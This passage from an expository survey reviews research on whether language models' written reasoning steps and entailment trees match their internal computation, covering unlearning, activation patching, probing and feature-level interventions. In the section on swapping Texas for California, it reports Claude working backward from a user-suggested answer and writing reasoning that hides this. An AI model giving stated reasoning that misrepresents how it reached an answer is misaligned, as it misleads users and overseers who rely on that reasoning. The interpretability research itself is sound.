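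Most of the gap disappeared when the models passed the structure to an outside tool that calculated the answer. Entailer and NELLIE already work similarly, since a program picks the answer from the trees' scores. But EntailmentBank has no rule like *C*, so a person or another model would have to decide what each edit implies.

### Removing a fact from the model

Deleting "a suit of armor is made of metal" from the text does not remove that knowledge from the model. In *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) try to remove such knowledge from the model itself.

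Their method starts by splitting the model's chain of thought into sentences. For each sentence, they train a fresh copy of the model to assign lower probability to the sentence's content words, changing only the weights that earlier research had identified as a store of facts. Then they ask the copy for an answer without any written reasoning. If training against at least one sentence changes the answer, they count the chain as faithful.

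They used only questions that a model answered the same way with and without written reasoning. The table shows the percentage of reasoning chains on science questions that their method and Lanham and colleagues' method of adding mistakes each counted as faithful.

| Model | ARC, unlearning | ARC, mistakes | OpenBookQA, unlearning | OpenBookQA, mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 8B | 39.6 | 16.2 | 44.3 | 18.0 |
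| LLaMA-3.2 3B | 64.4 | 31.1 | 68.6 | 45.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 40.0 | 31.6 | 60.0 | 35.7 |
| Phi-3 mini | 39.1 | 27.6 | 46.2 | 38.5 |

Unlearning gave the higher figure in every case, which supports the suspicion that editing the text misses some of the knowledge a model uses. The changes were also fairly precise. On average, the altered models gave their original answers to about 95–99% of other questions from the same dataset, and their scores on a general knowledge test barely changed.

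Tutek and colleagues treat their percentages as a lower bound because an unchanged answer doesn't necessarily mean the chain is unfaithful. The training may have failed to remove the knowledge, or the model may have reached the same answer another way. For example, a model might be able to infer that armor conducts electricity either from the fact that it is metal or from the fact that knights in armor are at risk from lightning.

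The percentages could also be too high. Chains of thought often end by stating the answer, and a model that has unlearned "a suit of armor conducts electricity" will probably change its answer whatever its reasoning was. A test on trees could avoid this by unlearning only the leaves and intermediate conclusions, not the hypothesis. Even then, unlearning one leaf might weaken closely related knowledge, and checking the model on other questions might not reveal this.

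In a separate study of 100 cases, people rated how well a reasoning step supported the answer. Their ratings correlated at only 0.15 with the effect of unlearning the step. The correlation rose to 0.27 after Tutek and colleagues left out steps whose unlearning made the model more confident in its answer. This fits Jacovi and Goldberg's warning that people can't judge faithfulness by reading an explanation.

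### Changing a step without changing its text

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called *activations*, for every token, based on the previous layer's activations. In *activation patching*, researchers run the model on two inputs and copy some of the activations from one run into the other. This changes the model's computation at one point without changing the text.

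Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) compared patching with text editing on the same problems in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* Each problem is a chain of two to six lookups in a list of facts about invented words, where every fact has the form "The *r* of *X* is *Y*". The model writes the result of each lookup, for example "Step 2: Grunkum", before giving its answer. The written steps are in effect a chain-shaped entailment tree in which each step combines the previous conclusion with one new fact.

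For every step, they prepared a variant of the problem in which one altered fact led to a different word, and the other facts led from that word to a definite final answer. They then copied the activations for the step from the variant into the original run. A step passed only if the model's answer changed to the predicted word. The test of influence in *RFEval* is looser, since any change of position passes.

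With Qwen3-4B, 76.9% of the stated steps passed. Copying the same activations to a random place in the text produced the predicted answer only 11.3% of the time. Changing the original fact in the prompt, which should be about as effective as any patch, produced it 83% of the time. In this task, then, the model usually used the steps it wrote.

Editing the text of the steps gave 88.2%, and Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates faithfulness by about 11 percentage points. This may be too strong, because a text edit removes the original word from the model's input, whereas a patch at one layer leaves it available to the layers below. Some of the gap could come from this difference between the methods rather than from steps that don't matter.

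For the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the share of steps that passed fell from 68.4% on problems with two lookups to 29.7% on problems with six, counting only problems it solved correctly. Its written steps were right, but many had little influence on the answer.

Because the words are invented, a model can't know the answers from training. Written steps probably matter less for ordinary science questions, which a model can answer from what it learned in training.

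### Finding trees in a network

Patching tests the steps a model writes. Other researchers look for a reasoning tree inside models that write no steps. Hou, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models*, looked for such a tree in a model's attention weights. They used a method called MechanisticProbe to try to predict from these weights which of the supplied statements belong in the gold tree and how high in the tree each one is.

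The predictor is deliberately simple, so that it can't solve the problem by itself. Each score also subtracts what the same method achieves with the attention of an untrained network:

*S* = (*F* − *F*ᵣₐₙ𝒹) / (1 − *F*ᵣₐₙ𝒹),

where *F* is the F1 score for the real model and *F*ᵣₐₙ𝒹 the one for the untrained network. A score of 0 means that training added nothing, and 1 means perfect recovery. The table shows the results, as percentages, for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA with four worked examples in its prompt.

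| Questions | Model's accuracy | Finding the needed statements | Placing them in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter, 4 statements | 95.1 | 44.8 | 93.3 |
| ProofWriter, 24 statements | 86.1 | 9.4 | 80.3 |
| ARC, trees of depth 1 | 56.3 | 97.5 | 61.7 |
| ARC, trees of depth 2 | 55.4 | 96.5 | 53.4 |

The ARC trees come from STREET, which takes its science questions from EntailmentBank, so this is the closest any of these studies comes to looking for EntailmentBank trees inside a model. The probe identified the needed statements almost perfectly, yet LLaMA answered over 40% of the questions wrongly. A model can evidently attend to the right facts without using them to reach an answer. The needed facts may also be easy to identify because they share words with the question.

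The second score gives little information about the shape of a tree, because the probe predicts only the height of each statement. In the Mars tree, all four leaves have the same height, so the probe's predictions couldn't show whether the model had paired them as in the tree. Hou and colleagues avoided this problem by using only trees with a single intermediate node at each height.

They ran one causal test, but on a different task, in which GPT-2 had learned to find the *k*-th smallest number in a list. Removing 10% of the heads (parts of the attention mechanism) that focused on numbers of a particular size greatly reduced accuracy, whereas removing 40% of the heads that focused on particular positions made little difference. For LLaMA and the science questions, they showed only that information about the tree was present.

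Zhong, He and colleagues (2026) can recover branches as well in *LLMs Think with DAGs*. They give a model a ProofWriter problem followed by only one statement from its proof. Simple predictors then use the model's activations to estimate how deep the statement is in the proof. For any two statements, they also estimate how far apart the two are and whether one directly supports the other. Combining these estimates gives a whole graph. In Qwen3-14B, recovery worked best with activations from the middle layers, which gave much better results than the statements alone or a plain list of their words.

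As Qwen3-14B wrote out its reasoning, the correct graph became easier to recover when the final answer was right, but not when it was wrong. Zhong and colleagues also shifted the activations of Qwen3-4B towards the correct graph as it wrote, which corrected some wrong answers. This is evidence that the model uses something related to the graph. But the shift affects all the selected statements at once, so it can't show that any particular step has the same role in the model's computation as in the proof.

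A readable pattern may also be unrelated to the mechanism researchers have in mind. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) examines models that reason in activations instead of words. Earlier work had found signs that these models explored several paths through a graph at once and gradually settled on the right one. The paper looked for those signs in comparison models that lacked the proposed mechanism or the special training. Some of the comparison models showed the same signs, and in other cases the pattern was reversed.

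### A small network that works backwards

The clearest match between a network and a step-by-step algorithm comes from a very small model. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a six-layer network with 1.2 million parameters to find paths through trees of 16 numbered nodes, with no sentences. The network receives the connections in random order, along with the root and a goal at the bottom of the tree, and must output the path between them. It was correct for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

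Suppose the path from the current node to the goal is 3, 7, 12, 15. The first layer attaches to each node the identity of the node above it. Each later layer can then move up one level, starting from the goal. The second layer finds 12, the third finds 7 and the fourth finds 3. The network now has the full path, so it can write 7 next.

Brinkmann and colleagues tested this account by swapping parts of the computation between trees. If the third layer really finds the node two levels above the goal, its attention output should be interchangeable between any two trees that have the same node in that place. They measured how much of the network's performance survived such swaps:

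*L*_CS = (*L*_scrubbed − *L*_random) / (*L*_model − *L*_random).

Here *L* is the prediction error in each of three cases: after the swap, for random guessing, and for the intact network. A value of 1 means the swap did not increase the error. The result was close to 1 for goals up to five levels away, the most that six layers can handle in this way.

For more distant goals, the network also climbs from other nodes in parallel and joins the partial paths, falling back on a rule of thumb if that fails. In these cases, the simple account no longer fits the last two layers. Because the network uses different methods for short and long paths, an explanation that is accurate for one may be wrong for the other.

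The network computes its path from the goal up to the root but writes it from the root down. Every node in the written path is still correct and has a counterpart in the computation. The same reversal could happen with an entailment tree in the line notation, which starts at the leaves even if the model started from the hypothesis. The tree would still correctly show which statements depend on which, but the order of its lines would not match the order of the model's reasoning.

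### Swapping Texas for California

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) looks for intermediate steps in the computation of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The natural entailment tree has two leaves: Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin. Claude answered "Austin" without writing any steps.

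To trace the computation, the researchers trained a substitute for part of the network, made up of 30 million *features*, which are patterns of activity that often stand for recognizable ideas, such as Texas or "say a capital". They drew a graph of how the features influenced each other and the answer. Because the graph describes the substitute, they checked it by changing the same features in Claude itself. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, Claude answered "Sacramento".

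This result matches the tree, which implies that if the state changes and the question still asks for its capital, the answer should be the new state's capital. A change to that capital is much stronger evidence than a change to an arbitrary wrong answer, and the wording can't explain it, because the prompt still mentions Dallas.

The graph also connects Dallas to Austin directly, without passing through Texas. The two-leaf tree is therefore accurate but incomplete, because Claude used both the inference through Texas and the direct shortcut. Lindsey and colleagues found parallel routes like this in almost every prompt they studied.

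Researchers also compared Claude's written reasoning with a graph of the computation behind it. When Claude needed the square root of 0.64, the graph showed it working from the square root of 64, as its reasoning implied. In another problem, Claude had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly, and multiply the result by 5. The user suggested that the final answer was 4. Claude gave the cosine as 0.8, and the graph showed that it got this number by dividing 4 by 5. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, Claude changed its reasoning to reach the new one.

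In the cosine problem, the model worked backward from the answer to get the cosine. Written as a tree, its reasoning would still look fine, because the leaf gives the cosine as 0.8 and the step correctly multiplies it by 5. A tree builder that receives the answer in advance could fill gaps in the same way. Tests of step validity and answer support would not reveal this, so someone would have to check the leaf itself or look inside the model.

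These examples are hand-picked successes. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then it captures only a small part of what the model does. The method also doesn't explain why the model attends to one part of a text rather than another, so it couldn't show why Claude used the suggested answer.

### What a full match would require

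A tree matches a model's computation if each node corresponds to something inside the model with the same causes and effects as that node in the tree. Researchers can test this by replacing activations from one input with those from another. *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (2020) tests a simple case in BERT, an early language model. The researchers suspected that certain activations recorded which of two words was more general, as with "trees" and "elms". If so, swapping in activations from another word pair should leave BERT's output unchanged when that pair has the same relation, and reverse it when the relation is opposite. The swaps had these effects in some groups of examples, the largest with 98, so the paper claims only a partial match.

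The same idea works for a node *v* in an entailment tree. Let *T*(*b*, *v* ← *s*) be the answer that the tree for question *b* implies when node *v* takes its value from another question *s*. Let *N*(*b*, *L* ← *s*) be the model's answer to *b* when the activations at location *L* come from its run on *s*. Location *L* corresponds to node *v* if

*N*(*b*, *L* ← *s*) = *T*(*b*, *v* ← *s*)

for nearly all pairs of questions. In the armor tree, *v* could be what the object is made of:

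- With activations from a question about a copper pan, the answer should still be yes, because copper is also a metal.
- With activations from a question about a wooden chair, the answer should become no, as long as the model knows that wood doesn't conduct.
- If the question says that the armor is oak instead of steel, the activations at *L* should change from metal to wood.
- If the experimenter then restores the original activations at *L*, the answer should go back to yes. If it doesn't, the information has another route to the answer, like the one from Dallas to Austin.

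Changing one branch of a tree should also leave the conclusions on the other branches unchanged. In the Mars tree, for example, changing the conclusion that Mars is a planet in the solar system should not affect the conclusion about gravity and the planets.

General rules would be the hardest nodes to test, because no ordinary question supplies another value for "metals conduct electricity" the way a question about a chair does for "made of metal". Unlearning might work better for these rules. Yes-or-no questions are also poorly suited to swapping, because a swap that merely confuses the model will often produce the predicted answer by chance. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane could generate 1,000 altered steps automatically because their facts all had the same form. For EntailmentBank, people or a capable model would have to write the alternatives and check what each one implied.

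A model can represent that armor is metal without anything like an English sentence, so even a perfect match between the tree and the model's computation would be in the nodes' meanings and connections, not their wording. The test also has to use the system that gave the answer, not a separate tree builder such as RLET.
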